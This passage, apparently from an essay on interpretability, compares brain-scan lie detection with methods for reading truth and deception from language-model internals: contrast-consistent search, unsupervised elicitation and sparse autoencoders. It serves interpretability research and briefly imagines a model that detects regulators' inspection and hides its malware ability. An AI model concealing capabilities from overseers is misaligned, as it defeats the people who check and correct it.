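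The court also heard a claim that confused the two directions of inference. Laken testified that in one study the method had cleared only 6 per cent of people who were telling the truth. But his report said that a positive result for someone who claims to be truthful is accurate only 6 per cent of the time, which is a different probability. Suppose the method flags every liar and 94 per cent of truthful people. If half of those tested are lying, a positive result is right 1 / (1 + 0.94), or about 52 per cent of the time. It would then be very weak evidence of lying and no evidence of honesty. Peter Imrey, a statistician who testified about the method, called the inference from the 6 per cent figure mathematically incorrect.

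Stranch's deeper worry was whether anyone could test the method on real lies at all. Laken himself had asked what the "real world baseline truth" would be. The experimenter in a mock crime knows who took the ring, but only Semrau knew whether he had meant to commit fraud, so nobody could check his scans against the facts. This obstacle is serious but probably not absolute, because researchers could in principle scan people while asking about events that other evidence later settles. The magistrate judge who first examined the evidence wrote that courts might one day admit such tests without a known real-world error rate, if scientists had tested them further and accepted them.

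### Which mental categories brain science should use

If people's categories limit what scans can show, one response is to derive better categories from brain activity. In 2005, Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued that researchers should label an area by what it contributes to all the tasks that activate it. Their example was an area low in the left side of the brain that responds more to written words than to checkerboards. Some researchers had called it an area for recognising the visual form of words, but it is also active in tasks without written words. Price and Friston suggested the broader label "sensorimotor integration". This label fits more of the evidence, but it applies to so many areas that it does little to distinguish this one.

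Michael Anderson argued in *After Phrenology* (2014) that, because most brain areas take part in many kinds of task, researchers should rely less on reverse inference and describe each area by its profile of activity across all of them. This approach doesn't assume that each area has one job, but researchers still have to list the kinds of task.

Poldrack and Yarkoni are less pessimistic about reverse inference and think narrower versions may work. For instance, if researchers already know that someone is reading, activity in a certain area might show that the person is recognising letters. But they doubt that scientists can find the parts of the mind by dividing up the brain and then matching the pieces to mental processes. The division that best describes brain activity will almost certainly not match concepts such as working memory.

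Poldrack and Yarkoni don't think psychologists can simply rely on their own concepts. More than 1,800 papers mentioned a "working memory task" in their title or abstract, yet psychologists define working memory in different ways. Some mean keeping a small amount of information active, and others include using that information to guide behaviour. Poldrack and Yarkoni know of no procedure for deciding when to give up such a concept. They would judge a replacement by whether it leads to better research, which nobody can know until someone has tried it.

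The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi (2023), in *Cognitive Kinds*, questions the assumption that a good mental category must match something in the brain. On his view, a category is real if it picks out properties linked by cause and effect, and neuroscientists and psychologists may have good reason to use different categories from each other. If he is right, the lack of a "lying area" would mean only that scans are a poor way to detect lying, and would be no evidence against lying as a category.

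### Categories from 18,155 articles

The most ambitious attempt to get categories from brain data is Beam, Potts and colleagues' *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology* (2021). They collected 18,155 imaging articles, which together reported 605,292 locations of brain activity, and proceeded as follows:

1. They compiled a list of 1,683 words and phrases for mental functions and tasks, such as "emotional memory" and "face identification task".
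2. For each article, they recorded which of these terms appeared in the text and which of 118 brain structures the reported locations fell in.
3. They calculated how much more often each term and structure occurred in the same article than they would by chance.
4. An algorithm grouped structures with similar terms into circuits.
5. For each circuit, they kept between 5 and 25 terms, choosing the number that gave the best predictions of structures from terms and of terms from structures. They named the circuit and its terms after the term that was most closely connected to the others.

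Beam and colleagues used 70 per cent of the articles to build the categories, 20 per cent to adjust them and 10 per cent to test them. The algorithm could produce from 2 to 50 circuits, and they stressed that no number was the right one. For most comparisons they used six: memory, reward, cognition, vision, language and manipulation. Unexpectedly, terms for emotion did not form their own domain but were spread across others, including memory. With eight circuits, memory and emotion became separate domains, centred on the hippocampus and the amygdala respectively.

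Beam and colleagues compared their domains with two sets of categories drawn up by experts: the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a framework of basic mental functions for psychiatric research, and the *DSM*, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. In articles set aside for testing, reported brain activity predicted the new domains' terms better than those of RDoC or the *DSM*. The comparison somewhat favoured the new domains, however, because Beam and colleagues had chosen their terms partly for how closely they were associated with brain activity, but chose the RDoC and *DSM* terms by similarity of meaning.

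Every candidate mental category came from the words in the articles, and the list of words came from existing sources, including RDoC itself. The method could therefore regroup familiar terms but could not have discovered something like the output-null patterns in the motor cortex, which have no everyday name. Beam and colleagues acknowledge that researchers tend to look for functions that psychologists have already described, and that this affects both the words and the locations in their data. The brain data still made a difference, since the categories they built from the words alone were closer to the experts' frameworks.

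Later researchers have relied less on the words in articles. In *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, Quah, Jo and colleagues (2025) analysed 84 whole-brain activity maps from 19 studies with 6,192 participants. They described each map as a mixture of one pattern common to all tasks and others specific to certain groups of tasks. The resulting model split RDoC's domain of cognitive systems into several. However, they built the model from 37 of the maps, which they had chosen to represent RDoC's domains evenly. The framework they were testing had therefore helped to determine the data, even though an algorithm can find such a split without any description of the tasks.

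A follow-up by Quah, Pirzada and colleagues, *Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models*, looked for patterns in individual people rather than group averages. It used scans from the Human Connectome Project, a large study of brain connections, in which people did tasks such as gambling, listening to stories and remembering pictures. None of the tasks required lying, so the scans could not have revealed a pattern specific to lying, if one exists.

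## Searching a language model for truth without labels

The researchers who studied lying in brain scans all started with answers or people they already had reason to think were dishonest. Researchers who train a probe to read truth from a language model usually need something similar, statements that people have labelled true or false. The probe may then learn people's mistakes, and people can't label answers to questions they can't answer themselves. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth without such labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in a model's activations that has the properties truth should have, whatever the right answers are.

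Burns and colleagues reasoned that a representation of truth should treat "yes" and "no" as opposites, because they can't both be the right answer to a clear question. They expected few other features in a model to do this.

### How the method works

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. They run both versions through the model and record the activation at the end of each, usually in the last layer.
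3. They subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation, and the average "no" activation from every "no" activation. This normalisation should remove the effect of the word itself, so that the main difference left within a pair is that one version is true and the other false.
4. They fit a probe and squeeze its score, *w · a + b*, into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make a penalty, called the loss, as small as possible on average.
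5. To answer a question, they average the probe's output for the "yes" version with one minus its output for the "no" version. If the result is above 0.5, the answer is yes.

Let *p⁺* be the probe's output for the "yes" version and *p⁻* its output for the "no" version. The loss for one pair is

(*p⁺* + *p⁻* − 1)² + min(*p⁺*, *p⁻*)²

where min(*p⁺*, *p⁻*) is the smaller of the two outputs. The first term is zero when the outputs add up to one. The second is small when at least one output is close to zero, so it penalises a probe that sits on the fence.

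Suppose *p⁺* is 0.8 and *p⁻* is 0.3. They add up to 1.1, which is 0.1 more than 1, so the first term is 0.1², or 0.01. The smaller output is 0.3, so the second term is 0.3², or 0.09. The loss is the sum of the two terms, 0.10. Step 5 gives (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75, which means yes. The table compares this pair of outputs with others.

| *p⁺* | *p⁻* | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
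| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

A probe could get a perfect score by giving 0.5 to everything if the loss had no second term, or by giving 0 to everything if it had no first term. The last two rows have the same loss although their answers are opposite.

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all weak by today's standards, on ten sets of questions, such as whether a film review is positive. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of these sets. For the other five, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' own answers were right 67.2 per cent of the time, after an adjustment that made both answers equally common. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 per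 cent.

Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8. Correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had a similar effect. The model could have represented the right answers while giving wrong ones, or the unfamiliar kind of text may have disrupted its answers. The researchers did not test the method on models that were lying.

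A simpler method did almost as well. It subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, known as the first principal component. It gave the right answer 70.1 per cent of the time, although it does not use the rule that the two outputs should add up to one.

### Other features that fit

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss does not single out truth. For any rule that sorts questions into two groups, a probe has zero loss if it answers yes to one group and no to the other with full confidence.

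For example, the rule could be "answer yes if the question mentions an animal". For "Are cats mammals?" and "Are spiders insects?", the probe gives 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version. For "Is Paris in France?" and "Is Rome in France?", it gives 0 to "yes" and 1 to "no". Each pair adds up to one and every value is 0 or 1, so the loss is zero, yet two of the four answers are wrong. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, any probe can be altered to give any answers without changing its loss.

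These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. A probe of the form *w · a + b* can't represent every rule, and truth might still be the easiest rule for training to find. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, several of them with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

In the first experiment, the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. The probes differed only in their random starting weights.

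Next, they introduced a character called Alice, described her as an expert on film reviews, and inserted "Alice thinks it's positive" or "Alice thinks it's negative" at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, they wrote in the prompt that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but left out her answer to the question being tested. Almost half the probes predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies but were fairly accurate on other topics.

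A probe trained with correct answers worked well in all these experiments, so the information was still in the activations. The unsupervised search found a more prominent feature instead. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the unsupervised probe may only have detected whether the "positive" or "negative" attributed to Alice matched the one at the end of the prompt. The name "Alice's opinion" may therefore be wrong too. Like "place cell", it contains a hypothesis that the data don't settle.

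Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, help explain why the probe tends to find prominent features. If activations hardly vary along some direction, both outputs stay near 0.5, so they add up to about one whatever the direction represents. The second term of the loss steers the probe away from such directions and towards those with a lot of variation. On five datasets where the full method did well, probes trained with only this term averaged between 81 and 100 per cent accuracy. Probes trained with only the first term, which pushes the two outputs to add up to one, averaged between 60 and 70 per cent. The method's success therefore depended less on the logical relation between yes and no than Burns and colleagues had supposed, and more on truth often being the most prominent difference in their pairs.

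### Negation

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tried simpler pairs, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Their probes achieved a very low loss but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time.

In two of the three reported layers, the probes had learned to detect negation. In one of these layers, the average output was 0.99 for sentences without a "not" and 0.01 for sentences with one. Such a probe almost minimises the loss, because every pair contains one sentence of each kind. The normalisation should have prevented this, but the probes behind these figures had an extra layer of units, so they could use differences that remain after subtracting the averages.

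Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes on statements that people had labelled true or false, following a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, but the labels did not solve the problem either. These probes were right about 82 per cent of the time on scientific facts and only 37 to 41 per cent of the time on negated versions of such facts. Adding negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53 and 60 per cent.

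Despite these results, later evidence suggests that language models do have a general representation of truth, at least for simple facts. Schouten and Bloem used sentences that placed a city in the right or wrong country, with and without "not". In the activations of Llama 2, they found one direction that separated true sentences from false ones, whether or not they contained "not", and another that separated sentences with "not" from those without. But to construct the sentences, they needed to know which country each city was in.

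Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a conceptual objection that would stand even if the probes had worked. The probabilities of any proposition and its negation add up to one, so coherence can't distinguish truth from many properties that resemble it. One of their examples is being believed by most people. On questions where most people take the same side, exactly one of a statement and its negation has this property, just as exactly one is true. A probe that tracked popular opinion would do well on common knowledge but repeat popular misconceptions.

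They add that the probe's output does not measure the model's confidence. If a probe gives 0.6 and 0.4 for a pair, it can always lower its loss by giving 0.99 and 0.01, whatever the model's confidence.

### What people still supplied

Contrast-consistent search fits its probe without labels, but people still brought in categories when they chose the data, named the result and checked it.

To construct the pairs, researchers need claims that can be true or false, so they can use "Are cats mammals?" but not "What should I cook tonight?" *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even this method requires data with clear positive and negative cases. The choice of pairs also shapes what a probe can find. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) applied the method to pairs such as "Women are too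 emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and measured how well the probe separated them. They call this probing without supervision, but they had decided beforehand which statements were harmful.

Someone also has to decide which end of the probe means "true", because the loss is the same either way. Burns and colleagues compared both readings with the correct answers and kept the better one. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle replace this step. "A and B" is true less often than "A" alone, so the end that the probe assigns to conjunctions less often should be "true". Little labelling is needed anyway, since a single question whose answer the model surely knows could also settle the matter. But neither solution distinguishes truth from Alice's opinion, because Alice presumably also accepts fewer conjunctions than single claims.

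Finally, the reported accuracies measure agreement with answers people supplied. They can show that a direction tracks truth, but they are an imperfect test of what the model believes. If a model has learned a misconception, a probe that reads its beliefs perfectly will give a wrong answer and score lower.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that represents something, from its content, which is what that state represents. Contrast-consistent search can find a candidate vehicle, such as a direction in activation space, but that direction might represent truth, popular opinion or Alice's opinion. Which of these it represents may depend on what produces activity along the direction, how the rest of the model uses that activity, or both.

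### Criteria for belief

The obvious defence is to add constraints for identifying truth. Collin Burns suggested in 2022 that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Each of these sets of beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own.

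Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out which constraints they would add. They propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy**: the representation should mostly be right about things the model can be expected to know.
- **Coherence**: it should respect logic and survive rewording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same score as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
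- **Uniformity**: the same way of reading it should work across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use**: the model should rely on it to produce its output, in the way that a believer relies on beliefs.

Accuracy alone is not enough because researchers can test it only on settled questions, where truth coincides with what textbooks contain and what most people accept. They can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should not accept both that it is even and that it is odd. However, the negation results show that things other than truth can also pass this test. Uniformity is partly for the researchers' convenience. A model could track truth differently for each subject, but a reading method that worked for only one subject would be little help with new questions.

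Testing whether a model uses a representation as a belief requires an intervention. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model recommends taking an umbrella rather than a newspaper out in the rain. Researchers then push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. The test is harder in general, because the effects of a belief depend on the system's other aims. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they produce different text.

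Together, the criteria rule out more than any one of them does alone. The "Banana" versus "Shed" distinction fails on accuracy, and a negation detector fails on both accuracy and coherence. The opinions of a well-informed character are harder to exclude, since they can be accurate, coherent and wide-ranging. The use criterion might separate them from the model's own beliefs, because the character's opinions should matter less to the model's output when the prompt has nothing to do with the character. But to run that test, researchers have to decide which behaviour should depend on the model's own beliefs. The defence is therefore a reasonable way to justify attributing beliefs to a model, but it relies on a theory of belief and on some known truths, so accepting it means giving up the strong claim for recordings.

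Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because they thought behaviour offered too little evidence. People reveal their beliefs when they bet, but there is no obvious way to pay a language model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) relies on behaviour instead, an approach closer to Dennett's. Smolin infers a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, from a model's outputs and tests whether it helps an observer predict how the model will respond to new prompts. It does for highly capable models, and the predictions generally improve with capability. This supports describing such models as having beliefs, although it doesn't identify any internal signal as the belief.

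### Later methods

Several researchers have tried to fix contrast-consistent search. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) introduced a method that sorts the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, so that a feature like "Banana" no longer stands out. The method improved accuracy in several settings.

Schouten and Bloem instead produce a ranked list of directions. For each direction, they measure how strongly the two activations in a pair oppose each other, relative to how much activations vary along that direction overall. If one direction ranks clearly above the rest, the pairs probably differ in one main respect. On a dataset about everyday causes and effects, two directions stood out. They read the sentences with the most extreme scores on the first and saw that it separated pleasant events, such as guests being gracious, from unpleasant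 ones, such as guests going hungry. The second predicted the correct answers with 70 per cent accuracy. The ranking is an improvement because it shows researchers that the data contain more than one contrast. Schouten and Bloem still had to read examples to name the first direction and use the answers to identify the second.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) had more success with a method that uses a model's output probabilities instead of its activations. The algorithm starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels to make the whole set more coherent. It hides each label in turn and checks the probability the model assigns to it, given all the others. Labels that follow a concept the model has already learned, such as correct arithmetic, are easy to predict. Labels would also be easy to predict if they were all "true", so the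 algorithm adds simple rules, such as that two different answers to a sum can't both be right.

Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct ones, both at checking solutions to maths problems and at recognising common misconceptions. The method also reached 80 per cent accuracy at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60 per cent for people. Wen and colleagues also gave it a task they had designed to be impossible. They told the model only to judge which of two poems was better, but counted the one that mentioned the sun as the correct answer, and the method did no better than chance.

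The poems show that the other successes depended on concepts the model had already learned from human text, such as truth and helpfulness, which people mentioned in the prompts. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes a theory of why such methods work, in which the most coherent answers are those with the shortest description, given what the model learned in its original training. It classes the full training process as semi-supervised, even though the search for coherence uses no labels.

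The most thorough stress test so far gave less encouraging results. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested old and new methods on data where truth was not the most prominent feature. When asked whether political statements were factually correct, all the methods except some that combined many probes gave answers that matched the speaker's political side better than the fact-checkers' ratings. In maths problems, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Extra punctuation had a smaller effect, and a change of tense had almost none.

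The methods also did poorly when trained on unbalanced data. Canavan and colleagues tested whether they could rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on examples that were at least 99 per cent safe. No method that learned from these examples ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one more than 75 per cent of the time. With the larger of two models, a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers did so 87 per cent of the time. The methods' outputs were also about as confident for political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as for arithmetic.

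Canavan and colleagues could detect these failures because they had the correct answers. They warn that someone using such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice would have no answers to check it against, and might not learn that it had failed until the damage was done.

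## Features extracted from language models without labels

Researchers who search for truth without labels still know what they hope to find, and they choose pairs of sentences to reveal it. A more ambitious method starts from ordinary text and has no target. An algorithm breaks a model's activations down into many recurring parts, and people or other models describe afterwards what each part represents. Researchers call each part a feature, meaning a direction or unit in the activations that they treat as representing one thing. This method is the closest that work on AI comes to what Buzsáki recommended for brains.

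### The case for starting without a theory

Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, helped found mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms of trained networks. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) describes it as studying small pieces of a network "without an a priori theory". He admits that this is a strange choice for people who care about large questions, such as whether a model will lie, but argues that people who start with those questions are easily misled. A network performs many computations that correlate with any plausible hypothesis, so people who look for support tend to find it even when they are wrong.

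His example is a network that classifies photographs. Such networks contain a detector for dogs' heads, and the layers just before it contain separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained on one of those earlier layers can add these signals together and predict very accurately whether a photograph shows a dog's head. The researcher would then report a detector for dogs' heads in a layer that detects only their parts. A probe for lying could go wrong in the same way, by adding up signals for secrecy, denial and blame.

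Olah wants to begin with small parts because people can check claims about them almost as they check mathematics. Researchers would study larger structures later, and could trace any claim about them back to the small parts. A complete list of features might eventually let researchers show that a model will never lie, though Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative. The idea also relies on a category from outside the network, since someone has to decide which features or combinations of features count as a lie.

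A researcher without a hypothesis can't use an ordinary significance test to decide whether a pattern is real. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, propose relying on the "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or a product of the instrument. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, he needed no theory of cells to know he had found something, because no flaw in a lens produces an image like that. They add that the pattern must not come from some other source. For example, some methods for showing which parts of an image matter to a network produce striking pictures that mostly copy the image. This condition is hard to meet in language models, because text has a lot of structure of its own.

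### How a sparse autoencoder works

Many researchers came to think that a network's individual units, or neurons, were the wrong parts to study, because one neuron often responds to things that seem unrelated. For example, the image model InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

The superposition hypothesis proposes that each neuron contributes to many concepts because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A network could do this by giving each concept a direction nearly at right angles to the others, though the concepts would interfere with each other somewhat. A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles.

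A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to recover such directions from a larger network's activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized model. It works as follows:

1. The researchers run a large amount of text through the model. For each token, which is a word or a piece of one, they record the activation *x* at one layer.
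2. The autoencoder calculates how active each feature is. For feature *i*, this strength is *fᵢ* = max(0, *wᵢ · x + bᵢ*), so it is never negative.
3. It multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, *dᵢ*, and adds up the results and a constant to get a reconstruction of the activation, *x̂*.
4. Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to make the loss as small as possible on average.

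The loss for one activation is

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σ *fᵢ* |*dᵢ*|

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, each multiplied by the length of its direction, and λ sets the weight of this sum. This penalty keeps most features at zero for any one token, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse. The formula in step 2 resembles that of a probe, except that nobody has sorted any examples into categories.

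Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. Let λ be 0.1 and the constant in step 3 be zero. The table compares some possible strengths for the three features.

| *f₁* | *f₂* | *f₃* | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
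| 0 | 0 | 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | (3, 0) | 16 | 0.3 | 16.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The first two rows both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower loss because it uses one feature with a strength of 5 instead of two features whose strengths add up to 7.

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the model's middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time. The features were far from the complete list that Olah hoped for. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so the features may miss up to 35 per cent of it. In the largest autoencoder, about 65 per cent of the features were "dead", meaning that they never became active in a sample of ten million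 tokens.

The researchers had to choose a layer, a body of text, a number of features and a value of λ, but they could do so without deciding what counts as a belief, a goal or a lie.

### How a feature gets its name

At this stage, a feature has only a number. To name it, someone collects the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common. Almost all the passages for feature 31,164,353 of the largest autoencoder mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so researchers usually have another language model read the passages and propose a label.

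Researchers then need to test the label on passages they did not use to write it. In one common test, a language model receives only the label and some new text, and predicts where the feature will be active. The closer its predictions are to the feature's recorded activation strengths, the better the label.

For four features with simple interpretations, Templeton and colleagues tested whether the concept is reliably present when the feature is active. They had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 examples per feature fitted the label. Examples that activated a feature strongly fitted well, but other bridges and monuments also weakly activated the Golden Gate Bridge feature. That feature responded to pictures of the bridge too, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. This is better evidence than the ratings, because we would expect this response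 if the label is right, and nobody had trained the autoencoder to produce it.

Researchers also wanted to establish that changing a feature's strength affects the output in a relevant way. Turning up the bridge feature, for example, should make the model mention the bridge in conversations about other things. Not every feature has this effect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether it will.

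A feature's label can fit the examples that activate it most strongly and still be wrong about most of the others. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes features that seemed precise but turned out to be vague. A feature that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. According to *NeuronScope* (2026), automatic methods make this worse when they allow only one description per neuron, because the result is a vague generalisation. Its method allows several descriptions and repeatedly revises them using the recorded activations.

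### Features for deception

Some of the features that Templeton and colleagues found were related to lying, deception and power-seeking. They cautioned against inferring too much from this, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

A feature might be active when a con artist explains a scheme, when a historian describes a forged letter and when a character in a novel betrays a friend. The label "deception" would fit because the concept is present in all three texts. But this would only show that the model represents deception in the text it processes, which it has to do to predict how such texts continue. The feature might be just as active while the model honestly explains how to recognise fraud.

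Some features in the same autoencoders respond both to computer code with a security flaw and to general discussion of security flaws. Templeton and colleagues rightly present this as a sign that the features are abstract. In a lie detector, however, the same abstraction would cause false alarms whenever somebody mentioned lying.

Intervening on a feature doesn't necessarily show what the feature does. If turning it up makes the model mislead a user, the feature can influence deceptive output, but it might do so by giving the model an aim or by making its output resemble the speech of dishonest characters in its training data. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that showing that a part matters is different from showing what it does. In one of their examples, briefly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their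 song at once, but birds that permanently lose the region recover their song. The brief silencing also disturbs circuits that receive signals from the region, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region itself does.

Researchers need a stricter definition to describe the model as deceiving someone. Williams and colleagues explain that, on the standard philosophical view, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to form a false belief. Lying means asserting something to someone without believing it. These definitions exclude jokes, fiction, role play and honest mistakes. A feature for deceiving should therefore be active when the model misleads a user in a conversation that never mentions deception, and inactive when it writes a villain's lines. To test this, researchers have to find conversations in which the model really is misleading the user, as do those who train probes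 on labelled deception.

The label researchers give a mechanism could still be too broad. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms inside a model. The first detects an inspection by regulators and hides the model's ability to write malware. The second withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and tells them to get emergency care. Researchers might class all three as deceptive because each conceals information, but only the first is clearly aimed at giving someone a false belief.

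### Whether the units are given or chosen

A feature's name also depends on how the autoencoder divides up the activations. In the example with the activation (3, 4), suppose the first direction stands for "red", the second for "square" and the third for "red square". An autoencoder with only the first two features would reconstruct the activation from "red" and "square", while one with all three would use "red square" alone. Both would reconstruct the same activation perfectly. Training favours the single feature because it lowers the penalty, which is not evidence that the model treats red squares as one thing.

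An autoencoder with 1 million features, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet's activity, had a feature for tourist attractions that responded to both the Golden Gate Bridge and the Eiffel Tower. An autoencoder with 34 million features had one specifically for the bridge. Researchers call it feature splitting when a larger autoencoder replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Hu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Leask and colleagues as evidence that there is no unique way to break a model's activity into such features. A larger autoencoder might likewise split "deception" into flattery, cover stories and bluffing at cards, and the training loss would not show which of these divisions a lie detector should use.

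Features can also change when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from different random starting weights. Hu and colleagues report a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) that individual features may be unstable while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. Two training runs may in effect find the same plane in the activation space but with different axes. Researchers name the axes, so they could end up with different names for the same plane.

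Experiments on networks with random weights are more troubling, since such networks have learned nothing. They suggest that researchers often can't tell from the usual summary scores whether an autoencoder has found something the network learned. This may be because the text already has the kind of structure that autoencoders extract, and a random network largely preserves it. The pattern the autoencoder finds would then fail Olah and Jermyn's condition that it must not come from another source. Some features of trained models clearly do reflect learning, but a high score alone doesn't show which ones.

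During 2026, several researchers argued for returning to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in one common type of layer are as sparse a set of units as an autoencoder's features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire published an essay arguing that neural networks are "already clean". He had helped to popularise the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but now thought that he and others had misread the evidence. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which he realised share a V-shaped outline. The neuron also responds to the corners of pool tables but not, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

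Cammarata gives a similar account of neurons in language models. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he later estimated that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. For a larger model, Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports his estimates that nearly 90 per cent had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Anthropic researchers reported separately in November that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

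Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. The definition affects the count because Cammarata allows a neuron with one main function to have related secondary ones. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata later revised the essay to clarify that the neuron in InceptionV1 still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. Both "cats and cars" and "V shapes" therefore correctly describe the neuron.

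Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's remark that calling a neuron mixed is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". One could say the same of calling it clean. But the choice between the two descriptions isn't arbitrary, because one can predict the neuron's response to pool tables by thinking of it as a V-shape detector, but not by thinking of it as a detector of cats and cars.

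One clear advantage of neurons over an autoencoder's features is that two teams studying the same model will have the same neurons. But agreeing on the parts wouldn't tell the teams what the parts do in combination. Nanda suggests that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. Similarly, a model might deceive someone without having a neuron for deception. Cammarata regards "deception" as a useful first framing of the problem, and expects the parts behind deceptive behaviour to have a finer structure that nobody will know without looking.

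### Descriptions in free text

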